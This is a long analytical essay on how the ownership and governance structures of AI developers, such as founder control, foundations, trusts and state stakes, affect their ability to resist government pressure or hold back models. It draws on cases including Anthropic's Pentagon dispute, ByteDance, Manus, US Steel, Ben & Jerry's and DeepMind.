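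The letter is weaker evidence that concentrated control made Meta easier to pressure. Zuckerberg said officials had pressed Meta's teams but didn't describe threats to himself. The committee also reported that Amazon changed how it promoted some books about vaccines after complaints from the White House, even though it had no controlling shareholder.

Pressure from Republicans may also have influenced when Zuckerberg wrote the letter. The committee's Republican majority had been investigating Meta, and in July 2024 Trump had publicly warned him to "be careful" over his past donations to election offices. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. A reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats, and Trump said, "Probably." Trump had an interest in claiming the credit, and Zuckerberg may have wanted the change anyway. Whatever his reasons,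 Zuckerberg could make the change without persuading a board that might have refused.

Adding decision-makers helps a developer resist pressure only if most of them are inclined to resist. If each person independently has a 30% chance of giving in, a majority of seven gives in about 13% of the time, compared with 30% for a single controller. If each has a 70% chance, the majority gives in about 87% of the time. Anthropic's Founder LLC requires at least four of seven founders to agree, so it should make the outcome that most of them already favor more likely.

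The assumption of independence is unrealistic, though, because a designation or a lost export licence harms the whole company, so all seven founders would face the same threat at once. Spreading out the votes protects a company better against pressure on individuals, such as a tax investigation or a threat to someone's other businesses.

Musk is exposed to that second kind of threat because he controls several companies. In June 2025, during a public quarrel, Trump suggested ending the government contracts of Musk's businesses. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to end. The government depended too much on Musk's rockets to carry out the threat.

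### The White House accord and the FTC inquiry

The government used gentler methods on the whole industry. On September 29, 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, the company joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Associated Press described it as an agreement for the companies to police themselves. The voluntary accord, which courts cannot enforce, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

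The accord matters for independence because it concerns how companies govern themselves. A voluntary committee doesn't give the government a vote, and Anthropic and OpenAI already had board committees for safety. But Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and in October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". A company might find it awkward to ignore advice from an official chosen by a president who also controls export licences and federal contracts.

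The day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had already been under way for weeks. No public evidence links it to the accord, and the agency also has ordinary reasons to investigate the industry, particularly after the Hugging Face break-in.

An inquiry can influence a company before it reaches any conclusion. Lawyers must collect documents, executives must prepare to testify, and a listed company may have to warn its shareholders. Companies can resist unreasonable demands in court, but a developer on better terms with the administration may hope the inquiry will end sooner. This gives executives a reason to avoid criticizing the government publicly, and outsiders would never learn what they had chosen not to say.

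States can apply similar pressure. Broadband Breakfast reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 over its testing practices, and that the company called the suit unfair. The same office can review changes to the OpenAI Foundation's control.

### Who should decide on military uses

The government's supporters argue that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military uses lawful tools. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off funds, but the public can't vote out Anthropic's founders. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful uses after the military has come to rely on that technology.

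Michael gave a practical version of the same argument on CNBC. The Pentagon's supply chain consists largely of companies that develop weapons, he said, so a product they can't use for weapons is a risk to that supply chain. A general who needs a model in battle can't wait for a company to grant an exception. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company for permission in real time. Anthropic denied wanting any say over particular operations, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought more than its terms of use.

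Anthropic's position is that refusing to sell something is different from controlling the buyer. Amodei acknowledged in February that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He offered to help the department replace Claude, and the department could then have used another supplier's model for anything the law allowed. A company also knows its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. If Claude can't reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians, an elected government's permission doesn't make it more accurate.

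The Pentagon's demand also depends heavily on what counts as "lawful". The executive branch initially interprets the law for itself, often in secret, and courts may take years to review surveillance programmes. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two limits would have barely restricted it at the time. The department was fighting mainly over who would decide what was allowed if its plans changed.

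A government should be able to choose a supplier that accepts its terms, and Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to do so. Punishing the rejected supplier by frightening away its other customers is harder to justify. Thayer's concern is more persuasive when the military has no good substitute, because a supplier's refusal then works like a veto. But in February 2026 Hegseth said that he had many other vendors to choose from.

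The D.C. Circuit's decision blurs this distinction because it treats a supplier's restrictions as a security risk in themselves. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that agencies could now use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose usage limits interfere with government operations. A developer could avoid this danger by never selling to the military, but then it would have no influence over the terms.

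Congress could settle some of this by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Neither a defense secretary nor a company's founders would then decide alone, and a developer that refused an illegal use could cite a statute. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, and that companies should help inform such decisions and not "make them alone". Until Congress acts, the limits depend on what each developer can negotiate, and developers now negotiate with the Pentagon knowing what happened to Anthropic.

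## Governments as shareholders

The US government pressured Anthropic through public orders, which the company could challenge in court. A government that owns part of a company can instead object in the boardroom, often before outsiders know a decision is pending. It can do this with only a golden share, a small holding, usually a government's, that carries a veto or a board seat under the company's charter or a contract.

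A government might have a board seat, a veto or a right to information at a developer that wants to hold back a finished model. A single government-appointed director would probably lose the board vote on that decision, but would see most of the board's papers, including the safety results. A veto would block only the decisions it covers, such as a sale of the company or a move abroad. A right to information would let officials prepare an order or an investigation before the company announced anything.

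*Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025) traces golden shares to Britain in the 1980s, when the government wanted to protect newly privatized companies from hostile foreign buyers. Other European governments copied the idea, then used it less after the European Court of Justice found that several of these shares illegally restricted the movement of capital. Caixin Global (2026) reports that governments now increasingly ask for golden shares in cross-border mergers so that officials can keep supervising a company after approving the deal.

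### One percent of ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary

ByteDance owns TikTok and develops the Doubao AI models. In April 2021 its main Chinese subsidiary sold a 1% stake to a company owned by three state bodies. BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021) identifies them as the national broadcaster, the Beijing government's investment arm, and a fund under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the internet. The stake sold for 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That values the subsidiary at around $31 million, which can't have been a market price for the business behind Douyin, TikTok's hugely popular Chinese sister app.

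The state shareholders chose one of the subsidiary's three directors, Wu Shugang, a Cyberspace Administration official. The Irish Times (2023) reports that the subsidiary's charter gives him a say in strategy, investment plans, mergers and the use of profits, and a vote on the group's top three executives and their pay. The other two directors can outvote him on some issues, but he has his own powers over content, including the right to appoint the group's chief censor. GW Law says the state's director may also chair a "content safety committee".

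Press accounts describe these powers in detail but don't identify a vote that Wu won or an appointment that he blocked. He may use the powers constantly, or executives may avoid proposing anything he would reject.

The state could already control ByteDance's content without a share. In April 2018 regulators ordered the company to shut down a popular joke app. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologized, and ByteDance said it would expand its team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Regulators also decide who may carry news online, and in 2017 they provided for "special management shares" in companies that do. Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025) summarizes an essay by the scholar Angela Xiao Wu, who argues that private platforms depended on streams of news data and gave the state some formal decision-making powers to obtain them.

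The government's stake is in the subsidiary, not in ByteDance's parent company. According to Euronews (2021), ByteDance told Reuters that the subsidiary covered only some of its Chinese video and information platforms and held some of their licences. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, could therefore tell the US Congress in 2023 that the Communist Party had no votes in ByteDance. Business Insider India contrasted his reply with the details of the subsidiary. In 2020, however, Beijing gained leverage over any sale of TikTok by putting recommendation algorithms under export control.

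The arrangement was also hard for outsiders to see. The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* cites a Reuters report that the parties agreed on the stake in late 2019, over a year before they registered it. An earlier chart of ByteDance's structure on the company's website did not explicitly mention state-owned companies, according to Fortune (2023). Sayari (2026), which sells data on corporate ownership, suggests that ByteDance may have renamed the subsidiary Beijing Douyin partly to obscure its links to the state. That is a guess, and a company might well name a subsidiary after its best-known product without that motive.

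### DeepSeek before and after state money

DeepSeek had no outside investors for years, so it is a good test of whether independence from investors also brings independence from the state. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded its research through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and owned nearly 90% of DeepSeek until 2026.

The state seems to have directed parts of DeepSeek's business anyway. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel and that provincial officials were screening investors who wanted to meet its leaders. That August, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, and that problems training on them had delayed its next model. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. DeepSeek also had its own reason to work with Huawei, because US export controls limited its access to Nvidia's best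 chips. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026).

DeepSeek then raised about $7.4 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that Liang contributed around $3 billion and that most outsiders had to invest through a partnership he manages. Those investors have no votes and can't sell for five years. According to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which cites a report that Reuters could not verify, a state-backed AI fund was the only outside investor that bought its shares directly, kept its votes and may sell earlier.

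The fund's exemption looks more important than its votes. It invested about $150 million, or 0.3% of a $50 billion company. If that valuation includes the new money, Liang would own about 83% after the round. If he also votes the partnership's shares, he would have about 91% of the votes, slightly more than before he accepted outside investors. The fund had earlier planned to lead the round. Liang may have negotiated a smaller stake for it, or officials may have decided they didn't need a bigger one.

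These figures are already out of date. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports another round of nearly $16 billion that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Without the terms of that round, the earlier figures can't show how many votes Liang has now. But the reported limits on travel, investors and chips all came before the state fund owned any shares.

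### How China reversed the sale of Manus

Butterfly Effect, the developer of Manus, tried to get out of the Chinese government's reach by moving abroad. Manus is an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports. When it launched in March 2025, the company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. That summer the company became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, and in December Meta bought it for more than $2 billion. No report of the deal mentions a Chinese state shareholder.

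Chinese regulators opened an investigation into Meta's acquisition of Manus in January 2026. In March they barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, and on April 27 the state planning agency ordered the companies to undo the deal. Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" (Liu (2026), *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus*). A person familiar with the agency's thinking said that a completed deal was hard to reverse and that the order was mainly a warning, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

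Meta acted on China's order and had cut its operational and data ties with Manus by June, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On August 11 Manus told users that it was becoming independent again. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) adds that Manus would delete some users' data from its months under Meta.

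Meta's reasons for complying are less clear. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* says that China claims authority over technology that domestic teams developed on its soil, wherever the company is registered. The travel ban probably contributed to Meta's decision, since it kept two founders within reach of the police. Chinese companies also spend billions of dollars a year advertising on Meta's main apps, although China blocks them, and this revenue may have influenced the decision too.

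IBTimes UK also cites a report that Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance now need Chinese government approval before accepting American capital. If the report is correct, the government can block American investment in these developers without owning shares in them.

### Intel and US Steel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows that the government had already awarded this money to Intel, most of it in grants to build factories. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies, but Tan kept his job.

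When Intel announced the deal, it said the government's stake came with no board seat or right to information. The government must normally vote as Intel's board recommends, which protects the directors from other investors. If every share votes, opponents of the board now need more than 55% of the other shares to win, instead of half.

The government may vote as it likes on anything that would breach the agreement or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. The second exception is broad and might cover a shareholder proposal to stop making chips for the military.

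The government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its contract manufacturing business falls below 51% within five years. This makes a sale more expensive but does not give the government a veto. If Intel's stock were at $40, the government would gain $4.8 billion at the other shareholders' expense.

The government has much stronger rights in US Steel, though it holds no economic stake. President Biden had blocked Nippon Steel of Japan from buying the company, and Trump allowed the purchase in June 2025 on condition of a golden share. The share lets the government appoint one director and veto a move of the headquarters, a transfer of jobs or production abroad, purchases of American competitors, and some plant closures. According to S&P Global, the charter gives the veto to Trump or his designee while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments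 at other times.

Trump used the golden share within three months. In September 2025, US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, and then reversed the decision. The White House said it had intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" (Transport Topics, 2025). The veto had worked without a vote and before Trump had a director on the board. He appointed one, a lawyer from the Commerce Department, two months later (Trump, 2025, *Letter of November 20, 2025*).

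Cooley and his colleagues, who advise companies on such deals, warn that the committee that reviews foreign investment could now demand golden shares from any business with a conceivable link to national or economic security. An AI developer could face that demand if it sold a large enough stake to a foreign investor.

### Proposals for federal stakes in AI developers

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a federal stake in the company to the administration in 2025, and senior officials had discussed taking stakes in the big AI companies by June 2026, according to Mint's *U.S. officials discuss taking financial stakes in AI industry*. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake, worth about $43 billion at its latest valuation. Altman wanted OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic each to contribute 5% to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend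 from oil. None of the other three had said whether it would, and the fund would probably need an act of Congress, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks in June, according to Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (2026).

A 5% stake would give the government little formal control, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director, but it would give the government a reason to want OpenAI's shares to rise. If delaying a dangerous model cut the company's value by a tenth, the fund would lose more than $4 billion, and officials would have to weigh that loss when deciding whether to order the delay. They might also favour OpenAI over competitors that had contributed nothing. Critics of the plan describe this conflict of interest, which could make the state too lenient as easily as too powerful.

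Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed going much further by transferring half of the equity in the top AI companies to a public fund. That stake alone would not give the fund control of Anthropic if the fund received ordinary Class A stock, because the founders' Class F share has 50.1% of the general vote. But Congress could change those terms by law.

The US administration has already influenced developers' model releases without owning a stake in the companies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI delayed the wider launch of its latest model at the administration's request. Around the same time, the administration ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its most advanced models, then lifted the order after Anthropic gave assurances that it had already made fixes.

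### Mistral and the French state

The French state investment bank, Bpifrance, has invested in Mistral, France's leading AI developer, since its first funding round in 2023. It invested again in September 2025, in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which became the largest shareholder with about 11%. Bpifrance invested alongside private funds, and France doesn't appear to have a golden share in Mistral.

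The French state would have to approve an American takeover of Mistral even if Bpifrance had sold all its shares. Under foreign investment rules, the economy minister must approve any foreign takeover of a French company that works on critical technologies, including AI. Investors from outside the European Union also need approval to pass 25% of the votes in an unlisted company. In 2020 France used these rules to stop the American company Teledyne from buying Photonis, which makes parts for night-vision equipment. The rules cover who may buy Mistral, but they give the minister no say over when it releases a model.

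### What the shares add

| Company | State's holding | What the state could do without it | What the holding adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary | 1% | Close apps, refuse news licences | A say in strategy, executives and content before decisions take effect |
| DeepSeek | About 0.3% in the first round | Limit travel and screen investors, according to press reports | Very few votes, unless unpublished terms give it more |
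| Manus | None reported | Stop founders leaving, reverse a sale | Nothing |
| Intel | 9.9% | Withhold grants and export licences | Profit from a rising share price, and a penalty if Intel sells its factories |
| US Steel | One share with no economic stake | Block the sale to Nippon Steel | A lasting veto over plant closures and moves abroad |
| Mistral | A minority stake through Bpifrance | Block a foreign takeover | No special rights that are public |

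US Steel is the clearest case of shares giving a government a new power. American law generally requires a company to notify its workers before it closes a plant, but not to get the president's approval. The government gave up its one-time power to block the merger in exchange for an indefinite veto over plant closures.

The government's stake in ByteDance mostly makes its existing powers easier to use. Shutting down an app angers its users and attracts attention, while a director who picks the chief censor can block the same material before anyone sees it. The Manus order shows the drawbacks of acting without such a stake. Manus did not return to independence until more than seven months after the sale, and Chinese founders learned to start their next company abroad. As one adviser to Chinese startups put it, "if you start in China, you stay in China". A veto in Manus's charter could have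 stopped the sale in December without any public order.

A government veto written into a company's charter is also harder to challenge. Anthropic could sue because the Pentagon had to rely on particular laws and justify its actions to judges. A company that put the veto in its own charter has much weaker grounds to sue, and the public may never learn that the government used it.

Founders with a majority of the votes can usually refuse to create a golden share for the government, because changing the charter normally requires shareholder approval. US Steel agreed to one because it wanted a merger that only the president could allow. An AI developer that badly needed an export licence, or federal approval for a foreign investor, would be in a similar position, whoever held its votes.

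## Testing whether a protection will hold

A structure protects a developer only if the people it should restrain can't remove it, and the company's documents usually show whether they can. A listed American company must file its charter, bylaws and most important contracts with its prospectus. If a private company is incorporated in Delaware, the state sells copies of its charter, but its bylaws and any agreements with investors usually aren't public.

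### Six checks

It helps to start from one decision, such as holding back a finished model, and look for the easiest way to overturn it.

1. Find out who elects and removes each director, seat by seat. Then check how many votes the decision needs. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, found that before its listing Anthropic could require the approval of 61% of its directors, or of one director elected by investors, for certain matters. The trust's four directors out of seven were only 57%. The names matter too, because in April 2026 one of those four was Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. It's a bad sign if a majority depends on a seat that someone else can block, or on a director who is close to the person the board supervises.

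2. Find every way to amend, waive or end the protection. A 75% threshold for shareholders means little if the guardians' own board can give the right away by a simple majority. The exact wording also matters. Not For Private Gain reads OpenAI's charter as letting two thirds of all shareholders remove a director, while Fried and Reiter read it as two thirds of the shares the Foundation doesn't own. When the Foundation owned 26%, its opponents needed about 67% of all shares on the first reading but only 49% on the second.

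3. Check mergers, asset sales and moves to another state. In Delaware, a class of shareholders can normally block a charter amendment that harms its rights, but a merger can wipe out the same rights without a separate vote. The safest charters therefore cover changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise", the words that won preferred shareholders a vote in *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998). Shareholders must approve a sale of substantially all the assets, but directors can usually sell or license less on their own, and a licence to one model might be enough to defeat a safety rule. A move can change who may sue. Since 2025 Texas has let listed companies require up to 3% of the stock for suits on the company's behalf, which would be $45 billion at a company worth $1.5 trillion.

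4. Work out who can sue, and whether they would want to. The worst case is a rule that only its likely violators can enforce. Being a founder and donor may not be enough, since a federal jury ruled against Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI on May 18, 2026, as Fortune (2026) reports. Speed also matters, because a judgment that arrives after a model's release can't delay it.

5. Find out who pays the guardians and who replaces them. Guardians who depend on the chief executive for their budget, lawyers and information can't easily oppose him. If they choose their own successors, outsiders can't pack the board, but nobody can correct a bad choice either.

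6. List what the company hasn't disclosed. For each missing document, assume the worst terms that fit the public facts and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, nobody outside the company can know whether the protection would hold. A secret threshold for removing the guardians is especially bad, because it may be the most important number in the whole structure.

### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

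Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978. By 1999 its stock had lost almost half its peak value, and in 2000 they sold it to Unilever, a consumer goods multinational that agreed to keep an independent board at the subsidiary.

Independent directors held nine of the board's 11 seats and chose their own colleagues and successors. Only a majority of them could remove an independent director. The board had the main responsibility for the company's social mission, directed its charitable giving, and could stop any use of the trademark that it reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled everything else, including finances and operations.

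Unilever and the board of Ben & Jerry's kept their disagreements private for two decades. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. In July 2021, the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, decided to end sales in the Palestinian territories occupied by Israel. Ben & Jerry's told its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", against the board's wishes.

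More than 30 American states had laws against boycotts of Israel, and at least six of them ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value. But it also published disappointing results that week, so the boycott probably explains only part of the fall.

In June 2022 Unilever gave Zinger permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent directors sued in July, after the transfer closed. A judge refused to block it, and the two sides settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose with its consent, and later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or their growers.

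The settlement led to another lawsuit. In March 2024 an arbitrator found that Unilever had reasonably rejected Mittal's first choice of recipients. The board sued that November, claiming that Unilever had blocked other donations, silenced the company on Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board. Unilever denied the claims. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year. Unilever said the trustees were resisting an audit.

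Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years. The limit counted years already served, so it removed Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the owner's two appointees.

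The former directors sued over these changes, and a federal judge dismissed major portions of their lawsuit on August 21, 2026, according to *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (Claims Journal, 2026). *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that some claims about corporate control and money survived.

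Five days later, Ben & Jerry's (2026) announced three new independent directors, all with backgrounds in civil rights or social justice. Cohen said that Magnum had no authority to appoint them. According to Nieuws.nl's *Oprichter Ben & Jerry's niet blij met nieuwe directeuren ijsmerk*, a company spokeswoman replied that Magnum had nothing to do with the appointments. But the original rules let independent directors choose their successors, and none were left. In January Magnum had reportedly planned to appoint a new chair, who would pick the others.

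The company also intends to replace the foundation entirely. In July the foundation had said its operations were at risk without new money, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation, according to Harvey (2026), *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*. By late October Cohen and Greenfield were discussing a buyout that would give employees shares, but Magnum said the brand was not for sale, according to Dnews' *Ben & Jerry's*.

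Ben & Jerry's still takes political stands. In Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), a spokesman listed recent ones on immigration enforcement, voting rights and refugees. The new board may agree with the old one on most issues, but the old directors lost the power to choose a cause that their owner found costly.

Several of the six checks would have exposed weaknesses in 2000. Unilever could sell part of the business, it funded the foundation, and its chief executive controlled the staff and the website. If the courts let Magnum's changes stand, the bylaws will have been the most important weakness. Still, the board had some real power for about 20 years, longer than any AI developer's structure has lasted.

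### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders sold their company first and tried to negotiate its independence afterwards. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold the London AI laboratory to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Google promised them that it would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and agreed to create an ethics board. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that the board was supposed to control any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. Neither company published the agreement or named the board's members, and a former employee told Business Insider in 2021 that the board had never met.

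DeepMind's founders began looking for a stronger arrangement after Google reorganized under a parent company, Alphabet, in 2015. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders described a plan to separate from Google and become a "global interest company", according to Business Insider. That isn't a legal category, so they later proposed a company limited by guarantee, a British type of company that has no shareholders and that charities often use. Alphabet would keep paying for the research and get an exclusive licence to the results, but would not be allowed to use them for weapons or surveillance. An independent board, including outsiders, would review how the technology was used.

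In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended them and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

Google never explained its decision publicly, but it had little reason to agree. It already owned all of DeepMind. Under the proposal, it would have kept paying while giving up ownership and accepting limits on what it could do with the results. In 2019, DeepMind lost £477 million and Alphabet forgave £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Almost all of DeepMind's revenue came from other Alphabet companies. Its founders had no votes they could use to force Google to agree. They and their researchers could threaten to leave, but they would have needed someone else to pay for a very expensive laboratory.

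Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in 2023. The next year, TIME reported that about 200 of DeepMind's employees had signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. They could cite only a promise from 2014, which they had no way to enforce.

DeepMind fails nearly every check because its plan for independence never became a binding document. Ben & Jerry's got better terms largely because it negotiated them before Unilever owned it. A developer's founders have the most bargaining power before they take an investor's money, when an investor who dislikes the terms can only decline to invest.

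### Fried and Reiter's case against mission guardians

Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, think the trouble at Ben & Jerry's shows a flaw in relying on "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can overrule investors for the sake of a mission. A company can reward directors for increasing profit because profit is easy to measure, but nobody can measure a benefit to humanity well enough to pay guardians for producing it. Guardians who answer to nobody also can't be dismissed for misjudging that benefit.

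Most critics worry that guardians will do too little, because the company needs money and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much, hurting investors while achieving the opposite of what they want, which they call "double trouble". Ben & Jerry's directors wanted its ice cream off the shelves in the occupied territories, but Zinger gained a permanent right to sell it there. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman partly over safety concerns, according to press reports, but he returned and several safety-minded colleagues left.

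Anthropic's failsafe let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The scholars call it a "kill switch" and expect it to deter trustees from acting unreasonably. They also think investors would hesitate to use it if humanity were really at risk, for fear of public criticism or government intervention. The scholars accept that it makes the trustees less able to protect the public.

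Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, before the listing. If Mowshowitz has read the later filing correctly, the listing took the switch away from outside investors, and Fried and Reiter's most important reason for thinking investors are safer at Anthropic than at OpenAI no longer applies.

Ben & Jerry's is the paper's only case from before the AI developers, which is very little evidence for a general rule. Even with OpenAI and Anthropic added, there were two breakdowns in about 35 company-years by the time the paper was written (25 at Ben & Jerry's, seven at OpenAI and three at Anthropic). If breakdowns happen at random, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one every five company-years to one every 140. The companies are also too different for a single rate to mean much. And the paper doesn't compare them with ordinary companies, whose directors also make disastrous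 decisions.

The Ben & Jerry's directors may instead have failed because they lacked power, since Unilever defeated the boycott through its control of the business. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues that a subsidiary with a social purpose is exposed to an "unchecked parent corporation". Fried and Reiter call the directors "fully insulated", but Magnum later removed three of them by changing a bylaw. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this objection in a footnote, replying that the change is under legal challenge and that everyone had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years.

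OpenAI is also an awkward example, because most of the harm to investors came from the employees' threat to leave. It is hard to establish whether OpenAI became less safe afterwards. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, which is relevant but doesn't make him wrong.

The paper is most persuasive on the narrower point that guardians can misjudge their own power. Ben & Jerry's directors announced a boycott but could not stop Unilever from selling the Israeli business, and OpenAI's directors dismissed a chief executive without knowing whether the staff would stay. Before acting, both boards should have looked for ways others could defeat them.

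Fried and Reiter also argue that even competent guardians have limited effect if only one or two developers have them, because competitors can take up whatever projects the guardians reject. A careful developer that delays for six months may then lose its lead without making the public much safer.

### A delay and a refusal under four structures

Suppose that a developer's chief executive, with the board's support, delays a major model for six months. Separately, he refuses a government's demand to remove limits on military use. The tables below show who could reverse each decision, under these assumptions:

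- Each developer has only one protective device, unlike Anthropic, which combines several.
- Under founder control, the founders elect every director, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. The foundation has the OpenAI Foundation's powers.
- The trust elects four of seven directors and can replace them freely. Ordinary shareholders elect the other three.
- Employees elect most directors and can recall them in a secret ballot, with one vote each. No leading AI developer gives its staff this much power, and Anthropic's Class E is much narrower.
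- The developer has a year's cash and has already secured its computing capacity, so no investor or supplier can force its hand within six months.
- The government owns no shares in the developer.
- The times are estimates, and assume that founders, trustees and the foundation can act without calling a shareholder meeting. (Delaware requires at least ten days' notice for one.)

| Structure | Who could reverse the delay | By what route | How fast |
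|---|---|---|---|
| Founder control | The founders | Tell the board to release the model, and replace directors who refuse | 1 to 3 days |
| Foundation | The foundation's directors | Replace the company's directors. If the safety committee ordered the delay, they must also change its decision or its members | Days, or a few weeks if the committee resists |
| Trust | Any four directors, or the trustees | A board vote, or new directors chosen by the trustees | Days for the board, weeks or months if the trustees must find candidates |
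| Employee vote | A majority of employees | Recall directors and elect others | 3 to 6 weeks |

Outside shareholders don't appear in the table because they can't elect a majority of the board under any of these structures. All four structures would therefore protect the delay from investors, as long as the developer had enough cash. If the developer had only two months' cash left, a lender could probably force the release under any of them.

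The structures don't stop insiders from changing their minds. A founder who gets nervous about a competitor in the second month can release the model that week. The foundation offers the most protection against this, because its safety committee can withhold approval even if the company's directors want to release. That advantage shrinks if the same people dominate both boards. Employees could also reverse the delay without a vote by threatening to resign together. At OpenAI, such a threat helped reverse a board decision in five days.

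| Structure | Who could give in to the government | Where officials could apply extra pressure | How fast the developer could give in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder control | The founders | Their other businesses and personal affairs | The same day |
| Foundation | The company's directors, or the foundation by replacing them | The charity's tax exemption and its state supervisors | Days |
| Trust | Any four directors, or the trustees by replacing them | The directors' and trustees' other jobs | Days for the board, weeks or months for the trustees |
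| Employee vote | The directors, or a majority of employees by recalling them | Visas and security clearances | Days for the board, 3 to 6 weeks for a ballot |

The government can punish the developer without waiting for any of these people, as it did three days after its ultimatum to Anthropic. Cutting off contracts makes refusing expensive while the government looks for another supplier, but it doesn't reverse the refusal. A law that compelled the developer to deliver the product would reverse it, no matter who held the votes.

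A slow procedure can help a developer that has already refused a government's terms. If accepting them required an employee ballot, a court might issue its first ruling before the staff voted (Anthropic got one 17 days after it sued), whereas a founder could accept them on the day of the ultimatum. But the ballot would protect the refusal only if the charter reserved the decision for the employees, so that the directors couldn't accept the terms by themselves.

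Combining protections can weaken them, as Anthropic's board shows. The founders decide three of its seven seats, and in April 2026 Daniela Amodei held one of the trust's four. If she still does, the founders could have four friendly votes, enough to end a delay that the other three trust directors supported. The trustees could respond by replacing her. But Head Topics' account of the fourth seat leaves open the possibility that hers is the one that needs the nominating committee's consent. If it is, replacing her would require the consent of a committee she sits on.
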